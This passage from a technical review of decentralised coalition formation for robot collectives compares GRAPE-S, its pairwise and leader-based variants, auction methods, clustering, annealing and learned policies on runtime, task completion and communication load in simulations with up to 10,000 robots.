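*GRAPE-S* is GRAPE with a different choice of utilities. The robots still exchange beliefs about the whole partition, and the belief with the most updates still wins. But each robot now compares every combination of a task and one of its own skills. If a task needs k robots with a skill and p are using that skill there, each of them gets

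e^(1 − p/k).

This is GRAPE's peaked reward with the total r set equal to k, so every place is worth the same. A robot gets 1 when the robots exactly fill the places, more when some places are empty, and less when there are too many robots.

In the example from the previous section, five agents chose between task 1, which needs three of them, and task 2, which needs two. GRAPE's rewards left four on task 1 and one on task 2, because task 1 paid more per place. With the new rewards, each agent gets:

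| Agents on the task | Task 1 (needs 3) | Task 2 (needs 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

The first agent joins task 1 and gets 1.95. The second prefers task 2, where it gets 1.65 instead of 1.40, and the third joins task 1 and gets 1.40. The last two agents take the remaining two places and get 1.00 each. After these five moves, both tasks are complete, with three agents on task 1 and two on task 2. Every agent now gets 1.00 and would get only 0.61 or 0.72 by switching.

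For any number of tasks, every stable partition fills every place if the robots are interchangeable and there are exactly as many robots as places. If a place is empty, some robot is either idle or on a crowded task, where it gets less than 1, and it would gain by moving to the empty place, where it would get at least 1. The same holds if each robot has a single skill, because robots with different skills never compete for a place and each skill forms its own game.

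Because the rewards are equal, the values the user gives to the tasks have no influence on what the robots do. Diehl and Adams defend this choice for missions with enough robots for every task. With too few, the robots can fail to complete any task even when they could complete one. Suppose six identical robots face two tasks that need five each. They settle with three on each task, so they complete neither, and percent utility is 0. This split gives the robots the highest possible total welfare, 8.95 (about 1.49 each). Five robots on one task and one on the other would complete a task but give the robots a total welfare of only 7.23.

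### A robot in the wrong place

Robots with several skills can block each other. Suppose three tasks need one robot each, one to watch, one to deliver and one to search:

- Robot A can only watch.
- Robot B can watch or deliver.
- Robot C can deliver or search.

The mission can be completed with A watching, B delivering and C searching. But suppose B starts out watching and C starts out delivering. A then joins B, since sharing the task gives it 0.37 and being idle gives it nothing. B would also get 0.37 by joining C, so it stays. C gets 1 for delivering and would get the same for searching, so it stays too. The partition is Nash stable even though nobody searches.

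*Pair-GRAPE-S* adds a second stage in which two robots can change assignments together. It also forbids a robot from joining a task whose places for that skill are full, so surplus robots stay idle. If a place is empty when GRAPE-S settles, an idle robot looks for another robot that could fill it and whose current job the idle robot could take over. In the example, if B is idle, it takes over the delivery and C goes to search. C's reward does not fall, because a full place gives a reward of 1 and an empty one gives at least 1.

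Diehl and Adams prove that the partition remains Nash stable after each exchange. Only the coalition that gains a robot changes size, so no coalition becomes more attractive to outsiders, and the robot that moved has already taken the best empty place. Each exchange puts one more idle robot to work, so n robots need at most n exchanges.

The result is *pairwise stable*, meaning that no two robots can gain by moving together, but the mission may still be incomplete. If A is the idle robot, it can take over only B's job, and B cannot search, so all three robots would have to move at once. Such cases are probably rare in a large collective, where an idle robot with several skills has hundreds of possible partners.

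### Two auctions for comparison

Diehl and Adams compared their algorithms with two auctions in which a program for each task bids to hire robots. A program for each skill tracks the wages of the robots that have it.

In *RACHNA*, a task hires a set of robots by offering their current wages plus a fixed increase for each robot, and it never offers more in total than its own value. If the increase is 1, a task worth 50 can never hire more than 50 robots, however many are available. The version tested, *RACHNA-dt*, sets the increase to 1/n, where n is the number of robots, so hiring all of them costs only 1 more than their current wages.

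In the *simultaneous descending auction* (SDA), robots' wages start just above the value of the most valuable task and fall step by step. A task that still needs robots bids when its value covers their wages, using a matching algorithm to choose which robots to bid for. The auction ends when every robot has a job or all wages have reached zero.

### Up to 1,000 robots on one computer

Diehl and Adams first simulated collectives of 100, 500 and 1,000 robots, with one task for every 100, 10 or 2 robots. They left out the 100-robot collective at one task per 100 robots, because it would have had only one task. Each robot had one or five skills out of a total of five or ten, which gave four mixtures of skills. They generated 25 random missions for each combination, 800 in total, and gave the tasks random values from 1 to 50. The tasks in each mission together needed exactly as many robots as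 the collective had.

The table shows the times for 1,000 robots.

| Skills per robot | GRAPE-S | Pair-GRAPE-S | SDA | RACHNA-dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | under 5 min | same as GRAPE-S | under 8 min | under 5 min |
| 5 of 5 | under 5 min | same as GRAPE-S | 20–30 min | under 5.5 min with 10 tasks, over 2 hours with 500 |
| 5 of 10 | up to 12 min | up to about 8 min | 20–30 min | about twice as long as GRAPE-S with 100 or 500 tasks |

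Pair-GRAPE-S differs from GRAPE-S only in the last row, where robots have different combinations of skills. With 500 tasks in that setting, GRAPE-S took a median of 5 minutes 22 seconds, narrowly missing the five-minute target. The median for Pair-GRAPE-S met the target in every setting, and only one of its runs took more than five minutes.

GRAPE-S completed every task in all the missions with the other three mixtures. In those missions the robots either had one skill each or were all alike, so every stable partition is complete by the argument above. Diehl and Adams also found that these runs took exactly n moves, one per robot. The argument doesn't cover the 200 trials in which each robot had five of the ten skills, but the median run there still reached 100%. The only result below 95% was 89.7%, in a mission with 100 robots and ten tasks, where leaving out one average task loses about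 a tenth of the value.

Pair-GRAPE-S completed all 200 of these missions, but it needed its second stage in 111 of them, far more often than GRAPE-S fell short. Diehl and Adams think this is because the limit on team sizes rules out some helpful moves. Suppose robot A can only watch, and robot C, which can watch or search, has taken the only place for watching. Without the limit, A joins C, the utility of each falls to 0.37, and C leaves to search. With the limit, A stays idle and C has no reason to move until the second stage. The limit still saved time overall because the robots made fewer moves.

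RACHNA-dt also completed every mission, and SDA never fell below 99.8%. The auctions therefore performed well but slowly on one computer with perfect communication. Diehl and Adams recommend RACHNA-dt for planning before a mission, when hours are available.

A central planner has a better option for these missions, though, because there are enough robots for every task. It doesn't have to choose between tasks, so filling the places is an ordinary matching problem between robots and places. With 1,000 robots that each have five of ten skills, there are about 500,000 possible robot-place pairs, and a standard matching algorithm needs about 20 million steps, which take a fraction of a second. These tests therefore show how well robots can coordinate without a central planner, but they show little about missions with too few robots, which are the hard ones.

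GRAPE-S's weakest measure was communication. Its messages totaled 30 MB for 100 robots, 750 MB for 500 and 3,000 MB for 1,000, and exceeded 10,000 MB in the worst runs with mixed skills. Of the two auctions, SDA stayed below about 650 MB, while RACHNA-dt reached 27,500 MB. Diehl and Adams had expected their algorithms to need less communication than both auctions, but report that the results did not support this.

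### Up to 500 robots on separate processors

Real robots compute in parallel, and their messages take time to arrive. To simulate these conditions more closely, Diehl and Adams ran 500 of the same missions on a university computing cluster, with one processor core for each robot. Every robot could reach every other, but messages could arrive late or get lost. The largest collective had 500 robots because the cluster could not support 1,000. They left out RACHNA-dt because it was too slow and stopped any run that reached an hour.

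| 500 robots | GRAPE-S | Pair-GRAPE-S | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 4 min 22 s | 3 min 33 s | stopped after 1 hour |
| Lowest percent utility | 96.7% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Total messages | 50–120 GB | 45–110 GB | under 0.5 GB |

The GRAPE methods became faster because each robot does a share of the work. GRAPE-S completed every task in 495 of the 500 missions and met both the five-minute and 95% thresholds in all 500. Pair-GRAPE-S needed its second stage in 80 of its 125 missions and completed them all.

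SDA scaled poorly. With 500 robots and 250 tasks, no run finished within the hour, and the median value was between 3% and 5%. Some runs that did finish also had low value, such as one with 100 robots that reached 63%. Auctions depend on up-to-date prices, so if a message is late or lost, a task may miss its chance to bid, or two tasks may win the same robot. Diehl and Adams conclude that auctions are best kept for small teams and for planning in advance. GRAPE-S tolerates late messages better because a robot that acted on an old belief adopts the newer one and chooses again.

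However, choosing again requires a lot of communication. With 500 robots, the total volume of messages was 70 to 160 times as large as in the simulation on one computer, because robots kept making moves based on outdated beliefs. Sending 50 GB over a shared radio channel that carries ten megabits a second would take about 11 hours. The five-minute results therefore depend on the cluster's very fast network, and Diehl and Adams say that a temporary network in the field could probably not carry this traffic.

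### One leader for each set of skills

Most of this communication is redundant in a large collective, because mass-produced robots come in a few types and robots with the same skills are equally useful for any task. Pusalkar and Adams describe two algorithms that exploit this.

The first, *LeaderGRAPE-S*, adds one extra robot for each skill to act as leader. The robots with that skill follow the leader and run GRAPE-S among themselves. With 10,000 robots that each have one of ten skills, there are ten games of about 1,000 robots instead of one game of 10,000. In GRAPE-S, every robot sends a message in each round, and a collective needs about one round per robot, so the number of messages grows as the square of the number of robots. Ten groups of 1,000 send 10 × 1,000² = 10 million messages, compared with 100 million for the whole collective. If every robot has two skills, it belongs to two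 groups of about 2,000, and the number of messages falls by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10, assuming the same number of rounds per robot.

The second algorithm, *LN-GRAPE-S* ("leader negotiation"), removes followers from the game entirely. For each set of skills, it picks one leader at random from the robots with exactly those skills. The leaders then play a hedonic game in which they assign their followers to tasks. With ten skills and at most two per robot, there are 10 single skills and 45 pairs, so at most 55 leaders negotiate on behalf of 10,000 robots. The group takes the limit of two skills from salps, marine animals that swim in long chains, on which it models its robots.

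A leader chooses in two steps:

1. For each task, it works out how many followers to send. This is the largest number of robots the task still needs for any of the leader's skills, or all of the leader's unassigned followers if there are fewer than that.
2. It works out how much this batch would add to the task and chooses the task where it adds the most.

To measure what a batch adds, Pusalkar and Adams give each skill on each task a score. If a task needs s units of a skill and has c, the score is

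c · e^(1 − c/s),

which rises from 0 to its maximum of s when the need is exactly met. Units beyond the need don't count. The leader's utility is the increase in the score, added up over its skills. This is a marginal contribution, like the rewards that kept two robots from crowding onto the same task in an earlier section, whereas GRAPE-S gives each robot the average c · e^(1 − c/s)/c.

After each round, the leaders compare beliefs as robots do in GRAPE, so they keep one leader's batch and the other leaders choose again. Unlike in GRAPE-S, a robot with two skills can use both on the same task.

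The convergence proof uses a potential function, the sum of the scores over all tasks and skills. When a leader sends a batch, only the scores for its own skills on that task change, so the potential rises by exactly the leader's gain. The moves must therefore end, as in the earlier games with a potential function. Pusalkar and Adams also bound the number of rounds by the product of the number of leaders, the number of tasks and the largest number of followers any leader has. For ten leaders with 1,000 followers each and 5,000 tasks, this bound is 50 million. But every batch puts at least one unassigned robot to work, and the published algorithm never takes a robot back, so 10,000 robots need at most 10,000 batches.

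### When the order of the leaders matters

Because leaders never take robots back, an early choice can make the mission impossible. Suppose task P needs four cameras and one gripper, and task Q needs two of each. Leader K has three robots with only a camera, and leader L has three robots with both. Both tasks can be done if K's robots and one of L's do P while L's other two do Q.

In the first round both leaders prefer P, where K's batch of three adds 3.85 and L's adds 4.85. A random number decides whose batch counts:

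| Batch that counts first | Second batch | Third batch | Potential after each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K sends 3 to P | L sends 2 to Q | L sends 1 to P | 3.85, 7.85, 9 | both tasks complete |
| L sends 3 to P | K sends 2 to Q | K sends 1 to P | 4.85, 6.85, 7 | P complete, Q has no grippers |

In the second case, L has put three grippers on a task that needs one. L could raise the potential from 7 to about 8.5 by moving one robot from P to Q, but the algorithm hands out only unassigned followers. Pusalkar and Adams call the final partition Nash stable, which is true in the narrow sense that no leader gains by sending out more robots. A leader may well gain by moving robots it has already sent.

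Sending robots in batches helps when there are too few for all the tasks. With six identical robots and two tasks that need five each, a single leader sends five to one task and the last robot to the other. The robots complete one task, whereas under GRAPE-S they complete none.

### Up to 10,000 robots

Pusalkar and Adams tested GRAPE-S, LeaderGRAPE-S and LN-GRAPE-S on the same 450 random missions. The collectives had 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 robots, and each robot had one or two of ten skills. The number of tasks was 1%, 10% or 50% of the number of robots. The table shows average times for the two larger sizes.

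| Robots | Skills each | Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 50 | 27 min | 1 min 38 s | 1 s |
| 5,000 | 1 | 500 | 2 h 6 min | 10 min 37 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 4 h 52 min | 15 min 43 s | 34 min 31 s |
| 5,000 | 2 | 50 | 46 min | 6 min 52 s | 11 s |
| 5,000 | 2 | 500 | 5 h 28 min | 42 min 45 s | 19 min 10 s |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 | 12 h 18 min | 1 h 3 min | 3 h 38 min |
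| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 3 h 37 min | 14 min 1 s | 9 s |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 16 h 54 min | 1 h 29 min | 25 min 30 s |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 39 h 23 min | 2 h 12 min | 4 h 19 min |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 6 h 2 min | 57 min | 49 s |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 43 h | 5 h 53 min | 1 h 54 min |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 107 h 13 min | 8 h 44 min | 24 h 30 min |

LN-GRAPE-S is very fast when a few tasks need large teams. With 10,000 one-skill robots and 100 tasks, each task needs about ten robots of each skill, and one batch can fill all of a task's places for a skill. The leaders therefore finish in at most 1,000 rounds, while GRAPE-S needs 10,000. With 5,000 tasks, the average team has two robots, so most batches contain one robot, and the leaders must also compare fifty times as many tasks in each round. LN-GRAPE-S then takes about two to three and a half times as long as LeaderGRAPE-S with 5,000 or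 10,000 robots, and four to nine times as long with 1,000.

Pusalkar and Adams report that LN-GRAPE-S was on average 29 times as fast as GRAPE-S, but the speedup varied widely. It was more than 1,000-fold with 10,000 one-skill robots and 100 tasks, and only 1.4-fold with 1,000 two-skill robots and 500 tasks, where LN-GRAPE-S took 4 minutes 13 seconds and GRAPE-S took 5 minutes 43 seconds.

There were 18 settings in all, counting those with 1,000 robots. Going by the averages, these met the five-minute target:

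| Algorithm | 1,000 robots | 5,000 robots | 10,000 robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE-S | all but two skills with 500 tasks | none | none | 5 of 18 |
| LeaderGRAPE-S | all | one skill with 50 tasks | none | 7 of 18 |
| LN-GRAPE-S | all | 50 tasks, and one skill with 500 tasks | 100 tasks | 11 of 18 |

One of the 11 settings fails because of quality, and it is the only one of the 18 in which LN-GRAPE-S did not complete every mission. It had 1,000 two-skill robots and ten tasks. The average percent utility was 89.5%, the lowest was 63%, and 60% of the runs left some task incomplete. Pusalkar and Adams give the same reason as in the example with cameras and grippers. With only ten tasks, a leader often has no task that needs both of its followers' skills in equal numbers, so it sends them where one skill goes to waste. LeaderGRAPE-S, which lets each robot use only one skill, completed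 every mission. *Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives* (Pusalkar, 2026) reports that LN-GRAPE-S completed 96% of missions.

The 50% that Jang and colleagues guarantee for GRAPE does not apply here, although Pusalkar and Adams point out that 63% is above it. The guarantee covers the sum of the agents' own utilities, while percent utility counts only completed tasks, and peaked rewards violate the guarantee's condition anyway. As the six robots with two tasks showed, a collective can have the highest possible welfare and a percent utility of 0. No lower limit on percent utility is known for any of the four algorithms, so 63% is only the worst result among the runs that Pusalkar and Adams tried.

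### How small the messages really are

The largest gain is in communication. For 10,000 two-skill robots with 5,000 tasks, GRAPE-S sent 5,706 MB on average, LeaderGRAPE-S 960 MB and LN-GRAPE-S 6.5 MB. Over all settings, LN-GRAPE-S sent 825 times less data than GRAPE-S and 121 times less than LeaderGRAPE-S. At ten megabits a second, 6.5 MB takes about five seconds to send.

These figures depend on what a message contains. For 1,000 one-skill robots, Pusalkar and Adams report 24 MB for GRAPE-S, while Diehl and Adams had reported 3,000 MB. If each robot sends one message in each of 1,000 rounds, they send a million messages in total. At that rate, 3,000 MB works out to about 3,000 bytes per message and 24 MB to 24 bytes, which is too few to list what all 1,000 robots are doing.

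The same arithmetic applies to LN-GRAPE-S. Only one batch counts per round, and each of the 5,000 tasks needs at least one batch, so there are at least 5,000 rounds. With 45 leaders, a total of 6.5 MB leaves less than 30 bytes per message. But a leader's belief records how many units of each of the ten skills every task has, which takes 50,000 numbers. Sending the full belief in every message, at one byte per number, would take more than 11 GB in total, or two and a half hours at ten megabits a second.

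Both totals would make sense if each message reported only the latest move. That is enough on a perfect network, where every message arrives in order. On a network that loses messages, leaders would sometimes have to send their whole belief so that others could catch up, and the total would lie between 6.5 MB and 11 GB. Either way, the advantage over GRAPE-S would remain, because 45 leaders send far fewer messages than 10,000 robots.

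### What the times measure

All 450 missions ran under favourable conditions, in which every robot could message every other instantly and the collective had the skills to complete every task. GRAPE-S ran on a different workstation from the two newer algorithms, so small differences in speed between it and them mean little.

One computer did the work of all the robots in turn, so the times in the table measure the total computation, which the robots would share on a real mission. If the work divides evenly, the 107 hours that GRAPE-S needed for the largest missions come to about 39 seconds for each of 10,000 robots. LN-GRAPE-S has only 45 leaders to share its 24.5 hours, which comes to 33 minutes each. When there are many small tasks, the ranking by speed could reverse on real robots, although the time GRAPE-S spends waiting for messages might cancel its advantage. Pusalkar and Adams plan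 to test all three algorithms on separate processors, which would show whether the ranking reverses.

The missions with one skill per robot are also an easy test. A leader whose robots have only one skill doesn't compete with any other leader, so if there are enough robots, it can go down the list of tasks and send each one the number of robots it requires, without messaging the other leaders. Negotiation matters only when robots have several skills or are in short supply. The tests include robots with several skills but no shortages.

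A central computer can also be very fast at this scale. Pusalkar and Adams cite a centralised hedonic method by Czarnecki and Dutta that assigned 2,000 robots to ten tasks in 1.57 seconds. It first matches each task with one suitable robot, then adds the others wherever their utility is highest. Pusalkar and Adams rule it out because it relies on constant contact with one machine. LN-GRAPE-S is a compromise, since its leaders must also stay in contact with one another, and if a leader fails, its followers have nothing to assign them. Pusalkar and Adams list leader failures as future work.

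The approach also depends on the robots having few skills. Suppose a collective has 10,000 robots with up to five skills each. With ten skills in total, there could be 637 different sets of skills, still far fewer than the number of robots. With 20 skills there could be 21,699, and most robots would then be leaders with few or no followers.

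## Moving several agents at once

Methods that move one agent at a time stop when no agent would gain by moving alone. In the four-agent game, they can stop at {a,c}, {b,d}, where everyone gets 2, even though everyone would get 3 if b and c swapped places. Neither b nor c would gain by moving first. If b joins a and c, its utility drops to 3 − 4 = −1 and welfare falls from 8 to 2. Welfare rises to 12 only after c then leaves to join d.

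A task that has no value until three robots join it causes the same problem. GRAPE-S avoids this by rewarding robots for joining an incomplete task, but this can fail when robots are scarce, as with the six robots that split evenly between two tasks needing five each. The alternative is to keep the true values and let several agents move together, but there are many more joint moves than single ones.

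The table shows how many moves are available to 1,000 agents in 50 coalitions of 20, where each agent can join any of the 49 other coalitions or start a new one. It also shows which moves improve three bad partitions. The first splits four agents into {a,c} and {b,d}, the second puts the same four agents in the grand coalition, and the third leaves a group of robots idle when a task needs three of them.

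| Move | Options | {a,c}, {b,d} | Grand coalition | Idle robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50,000 | no | no | no |
| Swap of two agents | 490,000 | yes | no | no |
| Merger of two coalitions | 1,225 | no | no | no |
| Split of one coalition into two | 26 million | no | yes | yes |
| Any two agents | 1.2 billion | yes | yes | no |
| Any three agents | 2 × 10¹³ | yes | yes | yes |

At a billion options a second, checking all joint moves by two agents takes just over a second, while checking those by three takes nearly six hours.

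### Swaps

In symmetric additively separable games, a swap changes only the pairs that include one of the two agents, so the internal value rises by exactly the sum of their gains. When b and c swap, each gains 1 and the internal value rises from 4 to 6. A program can therefore mix single-agent moves with swaps in which both agents gain, and it is still guaranteed to stop by the potential argument. If the program stores each agent's total value for each coalition, checking all 490,000 swaps takes milliseconds.

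Swaps also suit problems with fixed group sizes. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* proves that any sequence of swaps in which both agents gain eventually ends, whether agents care about the average distance, the largest distance or the share of members beyond a cutoff. Sorting the agents by position and cutting the line into groups of the required sizes gives a swap-stable partition without any search.

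Without a central computer, agents need to exchange messages to find swaps. Under GRAPE each agent knows only its own utilities, so b cannot tell that c would gain. Each agent would have to broadcast its total value for every coalition, or 50,000 numbers in all for 1,000 agents and 50 coalitions. Pair-GRAPE-S narrows the search to exchanges that put an idle robot to work.

### Moves by larger groups

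Grüttemeier, Morawietz and Sommer (2025), in *Fantastic Flips and Where to Find Them*, study how running time grows when a program may move up to k items at once between groups. They give evidence that for several such problems no algorithm can limit the exponential growth to k alone. But the search becomes much faster if the items fall into a few types whose members are interchangeable. The program then decides how many items of each type to move, instead of which ones, and goes through the groups one by one to find the best places for them.

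The method applies whenever the value of a partition is the sum of its groups' values, as it is for welfare. With three types of agent and 50 groups, and ignoring smaller factors, the bound is about 5.5 million steps for joint moves by up to three agents. The bound corresponds to about 13 seconds of computation for joint moves by up to five agents, and about ten minutes for up to six.

*A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (2007) allows only mergers and splits, and gives conditions under which every order of moves leads to the same final partition. In the four-agent game, the grand coalition can split directly into {a,b}, {c,d}. But the process gets stuck at {a,c}, {b,d}, because merging the two pairs or splitting either one lowers welfare from 8 to 4. Checking every split also becomes slow in large coalitions, because 20 agents can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways and 40 agents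 in about 550 billion.

A search can still get past such a dead end if it stores worse partitions and returns to them. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* that a swap is the same as two splits and two mergers. Their program, SALDAE, repeatedly takes the best partition on its list and adds the results of merging and splitting its coalitions. Whenever it finds a new best partition, it also evaluates the partitions on a path between the old best and the new one.

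In tests with up to 20 agents, SALDAE ran for no longer than an exact solver needed. When coalition values followed an exponential distribution, it found the optimum in 91% of runs, compared with 7% and 5% for two earlier methods. In tests with thousands of agents, where the optimum is unknown, it beat the best earlier method in most cases.

When agents decide for themselves, a joint move happens only if every mover gains. A partition is *strongly Nash stable* if there are no such moves, including ones that put the movers in different coalitions, as when b and c swap. *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* credits the concept to Karakaya. A strongly Nash stable partition is both Nash stable and core stable, so a game without a Nash stable partition, or without a core stable one, has no strongly Nash stable partition. In the four-agent game, {a,b}, {c,d} is strongly Nash stable for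 much the same reason that it is core stable.

### Accepting a worse partition for a while

Simulated annealing keeps to single-agent moves but sometimes accepts a bad one. In the version that Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz (2021), in *Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation*, tested, a program moves a random agent to a random task. It keeps the change if the total value rises, and otherwise with probability

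e^((new value − current value) / (t × best value so far)),

where t is 1 divided by the share of the time already used, minus 1. In the four-agent game, b's move lowers welfare from 8 to 2. If 8 is the best value so far, the program accepts the move with a probability of 47% halfway through the run, when t = 1, and 0.1% when it has used 90% of the time.

Each step takes very little computation, but c has to move before b moves back. With 1,000 agents and 50 tasks, any particular move comes up on average only once in 50,000 steps. A task that needs three robots requires two moves that lower the value before a third raises it. Präntare and colleagues found that annealing gave worse results as the number of agents increased to 1,000, although it was the only one of their methods that kept improving with more time.

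### Solving small clusters exactly

Martin, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering*, let a program consider every joint move within a small group of robots and tasks, and then change the groups. The planner can assign any value to each possible team on each task, and the team's score is that value minus the distance its members travel. In one example, a lone drone on a rescue mission earns 0, a drone with a ground vehicle 100, and two drones with a ground vehicle 120. With three types of robot and at most three robots per team, each task has only 19 possible teams.

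The aim is to maximise the total value of all teams, and idle robots add 0. All robots start idle, and a central computer repeats these steps:

1. Put each task in a cluster with the robots currently assigned to it. Each idle robot and each empty task starts as a cluster of its own.
2. Pick a cluster at random and merge it with another, as long as the result stays within a limit on robots and a limit on tasks. Continue until no two clusters can merge.
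3. Find the best assignment within each cluster, where any robot may change task or become idle.
4. Combine the results, dissolve the clusters and return to step 1.

Step 3 uses *branch and bound*. For each choice of how many robots to give each task, the program calculates an upper limit on the value. It starts with the most promising choice and skips any that cannot beat the best assignment found so far.

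If a cluster contains the three idle robots and the task that needs them, the program solves the earlier problem in one step, because it compares whole assignments instead of single moves. It also solves the case of six robots and two tasks that need five robots each. If teams of five are allowed, one cluster can hold all six robots and both tasks, and the best of its 3⁶ = 729 assignments sends five robots to the same task.

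The total value never falls, for the following reasons:

- No team is divided between clusters. The total value is therefore the sum of what the clusters are worth before step 3.
- Within each cluster, the present assignment is one of the options. The best assignment is worth at least as much.
- Each cluster's value stays the same or rises, and so does their sum.

This proof requires each robot to be in the same cluster as its current task. If two members of a three-robot team were in one cluster with the task and the third were in another, neither cluster could keep the team together, and the task's value could fall to 0.

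### How cluster size decides where the method gets stuck

As the rounds continue, the probability that the method has reached an assignment it can no longer improve approaches 1, but that assignment may not be the best overall. Martin and colleagues prove that, with random clustering, any further improvement would have to reassign more than a certain number of robots at once. This number depends on cluster size and does not limit how far the assignment's value can fall short of the best.

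If reassigning x robots would raise the total value, and the moves link all the affected teams together, then they involve at most x + 1 teams. If teams have at most L members, a cluster with room for L(x + 1) robots and x + 1 tasks can hold all of these teams. Random clustering will eventually produce such a cluster, so the method cannot stay stuck. If the moves fall into unconnected parts, at least one part raises the value by itself, and the same argument applies to it.

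For teams of up to three robots, this gives the following cluster sizes:

| Largest improvement the method is sure to find | Robots per cluster | Tasks per cluster | Assignments per cluster, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 6 | 2 | 729 |
| 2 robots | 9 | 3 | 262,144 |
| 3 robots | 12 | 4 | 244 million |

Martin and colleagues mostly used clusters of up to six robots and three tasks, with at most 4,096 assignments each. At that size, the guarantee covers only reassignments of one robot, as it would for a single-agent method on the same values. In practice, many larger changes also fit in a cluster. A swap between two full teams involves six robots and two tasks, and starting a three-robot task with idle robots involves three robots and one task. But if three full teams each have to pass a robot on to the next, the change involves nine robots, which is too many for one cluster, and the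 method can get stuck.

Even when a change fits in one cluster, the program can make it only in a round that groups the right tasks together. With 500 tasks and at most three per cluster, two particular tasks share a cluster in at most about one round in 250. Martin and colleagues therefore tried a second clustering method that favours neighbours and merges two clusters only if a robot in one can contribute to a task in the other. This rule excludes some clusters, so the guarantee no longer holds unless the program occasionally merges clusters at random.

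The computation per round grows in proportion to the total number of robots and tasks. With 1,000 robots and 500 tasks there are at most 1,500 clusters, so a round covers at most about six million assignments. However, computation rises quickly with team size. If each task needs ten robots, a cluster with two full teams has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) assignments. The method therefore works best with many small teams, where LN-GRAPE-S is slowest.

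### Results in simulation

The simulations placed robots of three types and tasks of ten types at random in a square, with at most three robots per team. On 500 small problems with 10 robots and 5 tasks, random clustering found the optimum in 99.6% of cases and the neighbour rule in 99.0%. Both averaged 99.9% of the optimal value.

Martin and colleagues compared five methods over 100 tests with 50 robots and 25 tasks. The table gives each method's average value as a percentage of the best solution any method found.

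| Method | After 0.1 s | After 0.5 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, neighbour rule | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Clustering, random | 87.4 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Simulated annealing | 82.7 | 91.4 | 97.8 |
| Group auction | 0 | 0 | 96.0 |
| Hedonic game | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

The group auction produces no solution at first because it evaluates every feasible team before bidding starts. By 0.1 seconds, the hedonic method had stopped and both versions of clustering were ahead of it. Martin and colleagues call the hedonic method computationally efficient and claim an advantage over it only in quality.

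The hedonic method lets each robot join the team where its marginal contribution is highest, so no robot starts a task that gives no reward until it is complete. GRAPE-S rewards robots for starting such tasks, so the hedonic method's low score is partly due to the choice of utilities. The auction scored exactly 96.0% in every test, which suggests that all 100 tests used the same problem. If so, the ranking is based on a single example, though restarts would not have brought the hedonic method level with the auction, since its best run reached only 78.1%.

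With 100 robots and 50 tasks, small clusters needed more rounds than large ones but converged in less time, while large clusters were less likely to end at a poor assignment. With 1,000 robots and 500 tasks, random clustering remained fast, but the neighbour rule slowed down, taking about three seconds for its first round because it has to compare so many clusters. These results assume one computer that knows every position and every team's value, and Martin and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.

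### Single moves with many restarts

Joint moves are not always necessary. Präntare and colleagues divided up to 1,000 agents among 50 tasks and found that single-agent moves, with restarts from new random orders, could beat both annealing and a more elaborate tree search. In their fastest method, each agent in turn joins the task where it adds the most value, and agents then keep moving as long as doing so raises the total value. The program can stop at any time and return the best assignment found so far.

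When each team's value was a random number between 0 and 1, this method reached 99% of the estimated optimum in under a second. When the values followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, it reached about 65, while the estimated optimum was 112.5. The first test is easier because no team can be worth more than 1, and teams close to that limit are common. In the second, the best assignments depend on extremely rare high-value teams. In both tests, a team's value is unrelated to its value with one more or one fewer member, so neither tests how well the method handles tasks that need a minimum number of robots.

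### Learned policies

Another approach is to train a neural network in advance, so that robots need very little computation during the mission. *Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Bezerra, dos Santos and Park, 2024) simulates identical robots on a grid where tasks need one, two or three robots and new tasks keep appearing. Each robot sees five cells around it and tells robots within eight cells which task it has chosen and which path it will take. It can switch tasks at every step.

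During training, the reward for completing a task is the square of the number of robots it needs. A three-robot task is worth 9, while three one-robot tasks are worth 3 in total, which encourages robots to gather. Training took up to 68 hours, but a trained robot needs about 2 milliseconds per decision. The policy beat an auction-type method in all ten settings. Its total reward grew in proportion to the number of robots, up to 1,000, when the grid and the number of tasks grew with them. Robots communicate only locally, but the method does not guarantee the quality or stability of the result.

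Learning to form coalitions is also difficult. On *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark in which two to four robots must cooperate on production steps, hand-written rules formed the required coalitions, but QMIX, a standard learning method, rarely succeeded at any difficulty level. Two other learning methods, including MAPPO, which Bezerra and colleagues extended, made many failed attempts on the medium level.

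*SADCHER* (Bichler, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora, 2025) trains a network on 250,000 optimally solved problems, each with three robots and eight tasks. The network predicts how useful each robot would be on each task, and an exact matching algorithm then chooses teams that have all the required skills. On new problems of the same size, the resulting schedules took 6.8% longer than the optimum, compared with 20.4% for a simple greedy rule. The method needed 22 milliseconds per decision, while an exact solver took 76 seconds on average. With 20 robots and more than 70 tasks, however, the greedy rule did better.

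*Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a learned policy inside a coalition game for delivery drones. A drone can divide its load among several tasks, so coalitions may overlap. The policy network replaces the hand-written rules that suggest which task a drone should try next. A potential function guarantees that the changes end in a Nash stable outcome, though two drones might still do better by changing their plans together. With 32 drones and 80 tasks, the cost was 39.76% lower than with hand-written rules.

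## Keeping a partition good as agents arrive and leave

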